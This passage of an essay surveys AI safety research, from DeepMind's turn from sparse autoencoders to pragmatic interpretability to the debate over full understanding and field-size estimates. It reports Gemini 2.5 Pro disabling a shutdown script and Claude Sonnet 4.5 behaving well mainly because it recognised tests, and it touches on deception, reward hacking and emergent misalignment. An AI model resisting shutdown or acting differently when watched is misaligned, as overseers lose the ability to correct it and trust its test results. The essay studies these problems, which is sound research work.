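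The comparison also slightly understates the tool's value. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it, which probably improved the linear probe's performance.

The team found this experiment disheartening but did not think it justified a change of direction by itself, so they also gave weight to similar results elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes across many datasets. The autoencoders sometimes performed better, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they compared them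 with a stronger method. Two of the paper's five authors also worked on DeepMind's study, so the two results are not fully independent.

Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The DeepMind researchers cite work by Farrell and colleagues on this, and a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than autoencoders did. As a partial exception, they cite a group at Anthropic that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology.

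Later evidence also counts against sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may organise information differently, but a method for finding a network's true features should do better on this test.

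### What autoencoders are still good for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can use it only for something they already know to look for, whereas an autoencoder can reveal things they had not thought of. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team came across latents that respond differently to a name depending on whether the model knows facts about it. By strengthening or weakening these latents, they could make the model invent answers about unknown people, or claim not to know things it did know.

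DeepMind therefore recommends autoencoders for exploration, but thinks a purpose-built dataset usually works better when a researcher has a definite question. The team made autoencoders a lower priority but kept developing them. In December 2025, three weeks after its essay on pragmatic interpretability, it released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of autoencoders for Google's open models.

The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had by then lowered his hopes for the field. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his view of it had shifted from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

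### The argument for proxy tasks

In its December essay, the DeepMind team generalises from this experience. It thinks researchers can easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress, and that a proxy task is the best protection. The team recommends starting a project with a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and then choosing a task on today's models. Success at the task should convince the researchers that they have come closer to the goal.

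In one example, the North Star is to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading clue that nobody can remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice that it is in training. For the proxy task, two researchers tried to stop a model from learning such a clue when every training example contained it, without changing the data. Several methods failed before the researchers succeeded by removing directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activity during training.

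The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. To find out why, the researchers read the model's written reasoning instead of looking inside the network. The model seemed confused by instructions both to finish a set of maths problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

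Researchers may still follow their curiosity within limits. The team aims to look for signs of progress after two weeks and to find a task that tests any insight. If a researcher cannot find one, the team recommends at most one extension. It allows more time for subjects such as new network designs, where experiments take longer.

The essay gives two reasons for wanting results within about ten years. AGI might arrive in two to five years, and research that pays off by then could matter most. The team also believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that people advance faster when they can check each one. This second reason would apply even in a field with no deadline, and the essay supports it mainly with the team's own experience.

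Complete reverse engineering looked a long way off for several reasons besides the autoencoders' errors. Modern models reason at length, use tools and converse over many turns, so there is far more to explain than a single prediction. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may also compensate, making that part look less important than it is. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest. If the team is right, partial explanations can be useful for a long time while complete ones remain out of reach.

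### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate was about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives a more complicated account.

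The figure comes from 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, often when nobody seemed to be watching. In one, it had been leaking a company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. The model never behaved badly, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

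The researchers suppressed the suspicion with steering vectors. To make one, they gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." and recorded its internal activity at the end of each. Subtracting the second record from the first gave a direction that roughly represented "fictional rather than real". They then reran the tests while pushing the model's activity in the opposite direction at every word. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts like this and took ten more from the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

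Every vector the researchers tried reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors, while most of the others produced 1–5% or none. As a control, they pushed along ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply the result of disturbing the model.

The 8% is therefore the top of a range, not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Picking the highest of several results tends to exaggerate, and eight bad actions in 100 trials are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The effect also varied between tests. Suppression produced one or a few bad actions in 50 trials in scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in scenarios about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had behaved badly in about 11% of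 the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, so some of the newer model's improvement was probably real.

Anthropic could not completely rule out that its steering vectors also affected the model's ethical behaviour directly. In one case, it thought the steering might have made the model reason worse. Even so, the experiment showed that a perfect score depended partly on the model's awareness of being tested, which is important to know before releasing the model.

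DeepMind concluded that researchers can do valuable work without understanding a model deeply. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods, and that autoencoders did not beat a vector made from a single pair of prompts, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions. But autoencoders did help Anthropic find the problem. It compared the model with an earlier version and looked for latents that had become more active on tests of misalignment. Several of these latents concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that training had made the model more alert to artificial situations. This fits DeepMind's view that autoencoders are best for exploration.

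The method detected evaluation awareness but did not remove it from later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Leo Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Four days after DeepMind's essay, Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may piece them together into a false picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, which often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when a model's behaviour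 fits several explanations, such as when the model may be hiding its aims.

He also expects AGI to be very different from current models. Knowing why an alignment method works lets researchers judge whether it will still work on a new system, or at least see when it is about to fail, which they can't do if they know only that it worked before. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism behind its steering result on Sonnet 4.5.

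DeepMind disputes how different the first dangerous systems will be from today's language models. If they arrive soon, it expects them to be similar, so experience with current models should carry over. It adds that much of what interpretability researchers learn about one system does not transfer well to others. Gao's argument is therefore stronger if AGI is far off or comes from a new kind of design, which is also when there would be the most time for ambitious research.

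The two sides agree that research needs feedback but disagree about what to measure. Gao proposes two kinds of test. For a feature, researchers describe what they think activates it, predict its activity from that description, and replace the real values in the network with the predictions. If the description is right, the network should perform as well as before. For a circuit, which is a group of connected parts that produces some behaviour, they change everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the behaviour still occurs.

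Gao sees the zero scores on the strictest tests as room for improvement, because researchers can pass weaker versions and gradually make them harder. He admits that this approach creates poor incentives, since a more rigorous paper may report results that look no more impressive than earlier ones. DeepMind would judge ambitious work like any other, by whether it helps with a task.

### The circuit-sparsity experiment

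Gao's best evidence is his team's own experiment. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to many others, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most connections had a strength of zero. After each training step, they kept the strongest connections in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer connections, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left.

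The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the model's error below a set limit, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They replaced each removed part with its average activity across the training data, so it could no longer respond to the input. In sparse models, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

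The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another detects which kind they are. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers needed about a day to work out a circuit like this.

The 2022 circuit that Gao uses for comparison identifies indirect objects. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". That circuit's attention heads have over 1,500 channels in total, compared with a handful in a sparse circuit, but it performs a different task and comes from an ordinary model. The 16-fold figure is a fairer measure of what sparsity achieves, because it compares equally capable models on the same tasks.

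A second circuit shows why a detailed explanation can be valuable. To choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 200 symbols they give only 0.01. The researchers predicted that a long enough list would make the model close only the inner bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

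This is the sort of evidence DeepMind asks for, since its essay lists inputs designed to fool a model as a good test of whether researchers understand it. The result also supports Gao's hope that knowledge gained from one system can apply to another, although both kinds of model were small and had learned from similar data.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most advanced systems. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and some parts of those circuits still had more than one role. A complete account of a complex behaviour in a more capable model would be enormous.

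They suggest two ways around this. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their internal activity, and to study only an important subject such as deception. In an early test, the team changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in a sparse model and translated the change into an ordinary model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

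Gao had conceded that randomly picked parts of these models were much harder to understand than those in his chosen circuits. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that many of the remaining connections make sense one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The study suggests that sparsity makes more of the network readable than a few favourable examples, but it does not reduce the computing power these models need.

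### Is full understanding possible?

The most detailed objection to Gao's goal came from the reader who thought AI systems contain too much detail for any human. The reader argued that weaker versions of the goal also run into problems. Even if a person only had to answer any particular question, given enough time, rather than hold the whole system in mind, being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which brings back all the detail. If a well-supported argument were enough, the reader thought self-repair would still make the goal difficult in practice, and that a goal this modest would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability.

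A supporter of ambitious work answered that pragmatic methods would become less reliable the more people depended on them. If developers train or select models to avoid a warning signal, they may end up with models that hide whatever sets it off. A deeper explanation might stay reliable for longer, because it would help developers correct the cause of a problem and not just the signal. This seems a good reason to want more than partial understanding, though it does not make complete understanding any more achievable. Gao and his co-authors themselves acknowledge that capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

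*AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, shows how hard it is to fully explain even a very small network. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions. ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but they put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

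Under ARC's unusually exact definition, explaining a network means being able to work out how often it is right from its structure, without running it on examples. ARC's simplest case is a 10-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC showed that the network effectively compares the first number times *a* with the second number times *b*. If *a* and *b* were equal, it would always be right. In the cases where errors are possible, *a* and *b* differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the two numbers are almost the same. For randomly drawn numbers, it should fail about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 trials, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

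ARC got this result by checking six cases separately. The number of cases grows exponentially with network depth, so the method soon becomes impractical. The 432-parameter network looks for the second-largest of ten numbers and succeeds 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Several of them track the largest number so far while leaving one number out, a sensible way to find the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial explanation into a good prediction of the trained network's accuracy. Running the network on random examples still gives a better estimate for the same amount of computation. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match that estimate with the same computation, and has set this as a public challenge.

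These results do not contradict Gao's, because his team explains how a network performs one narrow task, while ARC also wants to explain how often and why it fails. But language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to include explanations at least this difficult. DeepMind might question how much anyone can learn from such small networks, since it warns that their quirks may not appear in advanced systems. Still, the failure to explain a 432-parameter network is strong evidence that full understanding is not close.

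### Between the two positions

Other researchers have given up some rigour to study larger models. Anthropic's circuit tracing replaces parts of a model with a more readable imitation, built from features much like an autoencoder's. It then graphs how those features influence one another while the model answers a particular prompt. By late 2025 Anthropic had applied this method to models it offers to the public. DeepMind counts one of the method's findings, that a model can plan ahead without writing the plan down, among interpretability's successes.

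Gao and colleagues wrote that circuit tracing did not, at the time, fully explain what determines which words attention heads attend to, although a follow-up had made progress. It worked well only for one prompt at a time, because the general connections between features were too noisy to interpret. Its explanations can also reflect both the model and the imitation of it that the method uses. Gao still counts circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour for scale.

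Another approach is to train an AI system to do the interpreting. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes an assistant with two parts. An encoder reduces a model's internal activity to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. The decoder's answers therefore depend on concepts that a human can inspect.

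In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour, as an alternative to both pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. He thinks pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that ambitious work is very indirect and may be impossible. He argues that, with enough data, the assistant would have to understand the model thoroughly, and that people could improve it by adding data and computing power. They would then get useful answers without having to understand everything themselves.

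This avoids the objection that no person can hold all the detail, but it changes the goal, because the understanding would be inside another network that people would need grounds to trust. They can check its predictions about behaviour they can observe. They would find it harder to check its answers about a model that behaves well during every test, which is the case that worries Gao. This method can't settle the larger question of whether AI systems could take over interpretability research altogether.

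### Do metrics crowd out understanding?

The sharpest criticism of DeepMind's essay came from a reader called Richard, who thought its style of reasoning discouraged important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before coming up with them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He worried that younger researchers would give up on fundamental progress "before they even know what they've given up on". He said agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

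Rohin Shah, who works with the DeepMind team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the danger from AI. Richard explained that most of his complaint was about work aimed at persuading politicians, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled. He still worried that it would drift in the same direction, from fixing models to gathering evidence about them.

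The essay anticipated part of this, conceding that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that a two-week limit may sacrifice some of them. It answers that interpretability researchers already enjoy curiosity-driven work and probably do too much of it. It also argues that a proxy task can measure understanding, because any real explanation should let someone predict something new. Gao's bracket experiment supports this, since the prediction about long lists tested the explanation without replacing it.

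DeepMind's favourite example, the work on Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, fits its advice less well. According to the essay, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly so along the way. In another of his projects, on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant, the team worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding something useful. DeepMind attributes this success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. That may be right, but then the strongest evidence for proxy tasks is partly evidence for letting experienced people follow their curiosity.

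DeepMind and its critics can both take a warning about metrics from the history of sparse autoencoders. Researchers spent much of 2024 improving a number that was a poor measure of whether they understood anything. They noticed only when they ran a better test, which was to try the tool on a task that had nothing to do with interpretability. Researchers can pursue a metric at the expense of understanding in basic research just as they can in applied work.

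The team has since moved further from its original subject. In 2026 Joshua Engels and his colleagues published their updates under the name "Language Model Interpretability", without the word "mechanistic", and described their scope as "interpretability and adjacent areas". In one project, they are looking for ways to get a general impression of how a model behaves in training or in use, including behaviour that nobody expected.

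Asked in its own write-up whether it was just giving up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team answered "Maybe?" and agreed that, in a strict sense, it had given up on complete reverse engineering. It did not say that others should stop such work. Its advice was for the next researcher to join the field, who it thought would probably do more good on a pragmatic project. That depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work, which the team admitted it found hard to tell.

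## How far has the field moved toward quick results, and why?

Quick empirical research has grown much faster than slow theory, but the available figures show no general collapse in theoretical work. Most theoretical agendas had fewer than about ten people in both 2024 and 2025. The clearest loss is MIRI's agent foundations team. Much of the rest of the shift seems to come from new work on language models, in a field that was growing anyway.

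### Counting the researchers

The most detailed figures come from an annual survey of research agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to 30 November 2025. For most agendas, it estimates the number of full-time equivalents, counting two half-time researchers as one. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), made similar estimates.

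| Agenda | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General interpretability (2024), reverse engineering (2025) | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | no entry | 30–60 |
| Attacking models to find faults | 10–50 | 100+ |
| Control (getting safe work from untrusted models) | 9 | 5–50 |
| ARC's theory of explanations | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of concepts) | 1–10 | 1–10 |
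| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | no single entry | no estimate |

These are rough guesses. The reviewers were not specialists in most of the subjects, and spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. After the 2025 edition appeared, someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the titles of all three papers listed for the company were invented, although the links led to real work.

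The categories also changed between editions, and one person can appear in more than one category. The figure for pragmatic interpretability is especially doubtful. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), on the survey's website, lists ten researchers, including the philosopher David Chalmers. Arb Research gives the same ten names and the same estimate for a leftover category, "other interpretability", so it may have split one group in two without recounting.

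Taken at face value, reverse engineering had two to seven times as many people as pragmatic interpretability. According to the 2024 review, though, most researchers who work upward from a network's parts do not want a complete reconstruction, only models principled enough to expose problems such as deception. The 100 to 200 people counted under reverse engineering were therefore not necessarily all trying to explain whole networks. The survey period also ended just before Google DeepMind published its case for pragmatic work, so the figures don't measure how many people took its advice.

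Agent foundations researchers are even harder to count. Arb Research names eight people and gives no estimate. The 2024 review listed five of the eight together and estimated that their group amounted to two full-time researchers, so the eight may fill far fewer than eight full-time jobs. The 2025 edition's estimates for eight other theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, some counted twice. By comparison, more than 500 people worked on what the survey calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting it in response to its outputs.

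### A smaller share of a larger field

Arb Research thinks the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, a group that stays the same size loses a sixth of its share every year and about half in four years. Kosoy's agenda, for example, grew from about two people in 2023 to three in 2024, but its share of the field then fell because it still had three in 2025. By a rough count, the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in 2025, so three people would be half a percent of the technical staff.

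Stable estimates can also hide real losses. An agenda with a range of 1–10 could shrink from nine people to two without any change in the table. A change in an estimate doesn't always mean that people joined or left. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from over 1,000 in 2024 to over 500 in 2025, but the reviewers probably drew the boundary differently, since it is very unlikely that half of those people stopped training models.

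Counting papers makes the shift look larger. The survey's website lists 34 papers in 2025 on testing what models can do and another 13 on testing how well they act on their own (*Evals*, 2025). For agent foundations, Arb Research lists ten outputs, including blog posts. But an evaluation can become a paper in a few months, while a theorist may work for years before publishing anything. Arb Research concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so slow research is probably more common than the survey suggests.

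The survey also leaves out policy and advocacy, where some of the people and attention went. The 2024 review described MIRI as a policy organisation and excluded it for that reason. It also reported that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had made governance research its top recommendation after four years of recommending technical safety. If policy work were counted, slow technical research would have an even smaller share, and that share would probably be falling faster.

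### OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and have it take over much of the work. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

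Superalignment was mostly experimental, and its four-year timeline was short by the standards of agent foundations, so its end is a poor example of giving up slow theory. If Leike was right, the team lost a contest for resources inside the company, which had little to do with how long its research would take. The episode still shows that a company may drop a public four-year commitment within a year.

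Some of the research continued elsewhere, but probably on a smaller scale. One of the Superalignment team's main ideas was to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The 2024 review estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on this, and a year later Arb Research estimated 2 to 20. Arb also found that OpenAI had no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. OpenAI still had alignment and interpretability teams, and Leo Gao's research on readable models came out during the same period.

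The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a better example of a turn toward quick results. CLR tries to prevent s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale, and the 2024 review classed its approach as mathematics and philosophy. Much of that work concerned how powerful AI systems might avoid destructive conflict. The first research that CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes is an experimental programme on AI personas, the characters that language models adopt.

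CLR staff helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in unrelated situations. They later led work on a simple countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less inclined to behave badly when nobody asks. Anthropic found that this also helped against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. A small organisation had found something that a leading AI company could test on its own problems within a year. CLR's theoretical work on bargaining would be unlikely to get such a quick response.

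CLR still does theoretical work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how two parties bargain that leave neither worse off. For instance, two AI systems might agree that if negotiations fail, they will settle the matter by a simulated fight instead of a real one. But CLR now wants to turn this work into practical requests to AI companies, which gives even the theory a near-term purpose. For 2026 it planned to hire one to three empirical researchers and one conceptual researcher.

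CLR says it chose the new direction because malicious personas would be especially dangerous in terms of s-risks. Leadership changes may also have contributed. CLR's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August, though CLR doesn't attribute the new direction to these departures.

### Who still pays for slow theory?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept roughly the same small staff for its theory of explanations. The theory still has far to go, as its difficulties with a 432-parameter network show. The 2024 review found $1.7 million in publicly announced funding for it over 2023 and 2024. That review listed Dávid Matolcsi among the agenda's researchers, but a year later Arb Research's survey listed him as its critic, with an article on the obstacles it faces. ARC continued the work despite his criticism.

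Governments have become important supporters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 5 to 10 people working on what the survey calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough good data, training time and computing capacity. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. A theorist might try to prove that honest arguments win if the judge is careful enough and training lasts long enough. The proof would not establish how much care or training is enough, so the researchers also look for ways to show that a real system has come close to the ideal case.

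AISI also supports outside research through its Alignment Project. This includes work on learning theory, because a model can do well in training and still act unsafely in a new setting. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for understanding how training shapes a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations, and using that understanding to control it. These aims are close to Kosoy's concerns, and by 2025 her agenda had support from AISI and from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government body.

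ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also has a long-term goal. It is part of a wider effort to build AI systems whose actions come with mathematical guarantees, for example by adding a gatekeeper that allows only actions it can prove safe. Estimated staff for the whole effort went from 10–50 in 2024 to 10–100 in 2025. These estimates don't suggest a retreat, but they are too broad to show whether ARIA changed its programme's plans.

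Some of MIRI's former researchers also continued their work. Abram Demski published more on how an agent can trust a modified version of itself. Arb Research quotes his recollection that research partnerships in the field had tended to drift apart over a decade. In spring 2025 this seemed to reverse, and his discussions with Scott Garrabrant and others became "more concrete, more actionable". They kept collaborating after losing an employer, although it's hard to know what they would have achieved with one.

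### Why did quick work grow?

Short timelines influenced some decisions, including MIRI's. Leaders of three large AI companies had given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automated AI research. But *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial written for the survey, put the range among well-known commentators on AGI at 2 to 20 years, which is too wide to rule out slow research. If timelines were the main cause, the small theoretical agendas should also all have shrunk, and the estimates don't show that.

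Disappointing results explain some moves but not the overall pattern. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, a 2024 collection of researchers' opinions, Neel Nanda called sparse autoencoders "a really big deal" in interpretability. His team made them a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. Yet the estimated number of people working on them rose that year, and Arb Research lists 44 outputs on the subject, more than for any other kind of interpretability. Many of those projects had probably begun before the disappointing results were known. In agent foundations, discouragement may have spread more easily because MIRI had created and promoted the agenda. One theorist whom MIRI had once paid thought many people took its retreat to mean every similar approach was hopeless.

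The explanation that best fits the figures is that researchers now have better models to study. A decade ago, those who worried about deceptive or power-seeking AI had few systems on which to test their ideas, and many therefore worked on theory. An anonymous contributor to the 2024 collection reported much better "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. Emergent misalignment was not listed as an agenda in the 2024 edition of the survey, but by November 2025 it had 10 to 50 people and 17 listed outputs. Such areas can grow without anyone leaving theory, which is why theory could lose so much of its share while losing few people.

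Funding seems to favour legible work. Redwood Research, which developed the control agenda, had nine people and $6.4 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, or about $710,000 per person. Kosoy's agenda had three people and $123,000, or $41,000 per person. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because experiments need engineers and computers, and not all funding is public. ARC had $1.7 million for at most ten people, so slow theory can also attract substantial funding. Arb Research stopped collecting funding figures in 2025, so its survey can't show whether the gap has grown.

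Theorists have trouble explaining to funders what would count as success. Alex Altair writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the subject is neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and that this is one reason many people do not "get" it. A mathematician can publish a correct theorem whether or not it describes anything real. Altair uses mostly mathematical methods, but he wants to understand real agents, so a correct theorem may still be worthless to him, and a funder cannot judge it by checking the proof alone.

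Training programmes may reinforce the preference for quick results. MATS, a large programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, gives them a few months to produce something, and many interpretability projects fit in that time. CLR hired Daniel Tan from its summer fellowship to join its empirical team. But short programmes can also teach theory, as Altair's Dovetail fellowship does for people who want to work on agent foundations. A programme's output also depends on its mentors, and there are many more mentors for empirical work.

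### Do researchers choose problems because they are easy?

John Wentworth, who leads much of the work on natural abstractions, made the harshest version of the incentive argument in December 2024. He compared alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his view, most of the field works on problems it can make progress on and avoids those that would decide whether humanity survives. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who choose easier problems have results to show, which bring in money and students, and the students learn to choose similar problems.

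The survey is consistent with this account but cannot confirm it. Wentworth has to show both that researchers choose tractable problems and that those problems matter less. The growth of emergent misalignment research supports the first claim but not the second, since alignment researchers should want to understand models that become malicious after narrow training.

Altair's critics answer that researchers need feedback to make progress on any problem, important or not. Altair had written that he could hardly imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work. One reader found this astonishing, because theorists use experiments to learn whether their mathematics describes anything real. Another thought the relevance of experiments depended on what agents turn out to be like. Computer scientists discovered the limits of computation largely by proof, and theorists may be able to study agents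 the same way. But agents may resemble ecosystems or economies, where a few elegant theorems hold and most behaviour has to be observed or simulated. Nobody knows yet which comparison is right, so a theorist who ignores experiments is taking a considerable risk.

Choosing a more tractable version of a hard problem does not always help. In the discussion under the 2024 review, a reader quotes the researcher Adam Gleave on theoretical work toward safe AI with mathematical guarantees. Gleave doubted that the ambitious versions were feasible, and he thought one of the more achievable results was "theoretically neat" but avoided the hard parts of the safety problem. The reader fairly objected that Gleave gave no reasons, but many slow programmes face the same dilemma.

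The theorist who regretted MIRI's influence proposed combining mathematical theory with experiments to test it. ARC already does something like this with its tests on small networks. These tests can show within months that an idea has failed, even if a useful method is many years away.

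## How can a slow programme be told from a failed one?

Slow programmes and failed ones look alike for years, because neither produces much that anyone can use. Suppose a funder gives a theoretical programme a 20% chance of being sound and expects even a sound one to need about fifteen years. A sound programme might then have a 5% chance of producing something useful in its first five years, and an unsound one no chance at all. If five years pass with nothing useful, the chance that the programme is sound falls only from 20% to about 19%:

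(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.19

A better test would be one that a sound programme would probably pass by then and an unsound one would probably fail. Researchers and philosophers have suggested several such tests, and each gives the wrong result in some cases. MIRI's 2017 engineering push, agent foundations and sparse autoencoders are good test cases because, for each, an organisation that once invested heavily has since cut back.

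### Proxy tasks and internal measures

Google DeepMind's preferred test is success on a proxy task. Its researchers had hoped that an autoencoder could turn any pattern of activity inside a model into something readable. They say they learned little about whether it could in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many people to the technique. They learned much more from comparing autoencoders with simple probes than from falling reconstruction error, and they doubt they could have reached a confident decision without tests of this kind.

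Internal measures were no better a guide to how the 2017 push was going. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected, a year after MIRI had described progress as steady. Researchers can tell that they have made progress without knowing how much work remains.

A method can fail its proxy task and still be good at something else, as autoencoders were at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. Some goals also have no good proxy task yet. DeepMind accepts this and usually recommends waiting until more capable models make better tasks possible. That is sensible for an experiment that takes a few weeks once the right model exists, but poor advice for a serial programme like agent foundations, where every year of waiting delays the final result by a year.

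### New predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by whether it predicts anything new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought of a programme as a series of theories with the same core assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers protect the core by changing something less central. Lakatos did not object to this in itself. He called a programme progressive if each new theory predicts something that earlier and rival theories do not, and some of these predictions come true. If the theories predict nothing new, or their new predictions keep failing, it is degenerating. Newton's physics passed this test when a comet returned decades later, as Edmond Halley had calculated. Lakatos thought Marxism failed it because its supporters kept explaining away wrong predictions.

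Autoencoders have a mixed record by this standard. DeepMind wrongly predicted that autoencoder probes would work better on unfamiliar prompts. One of the team's explanations was that the autoencoders had missed some of the right concepts, which would leave the core idea intact. Lakatos would have allowed that explanation if it led to a new test. It did, but extra training only partly closed the gap. The latents that seemed to track whether a model can recall facts about a person did better, because changing them changed the model's answers as this interpretation implies.

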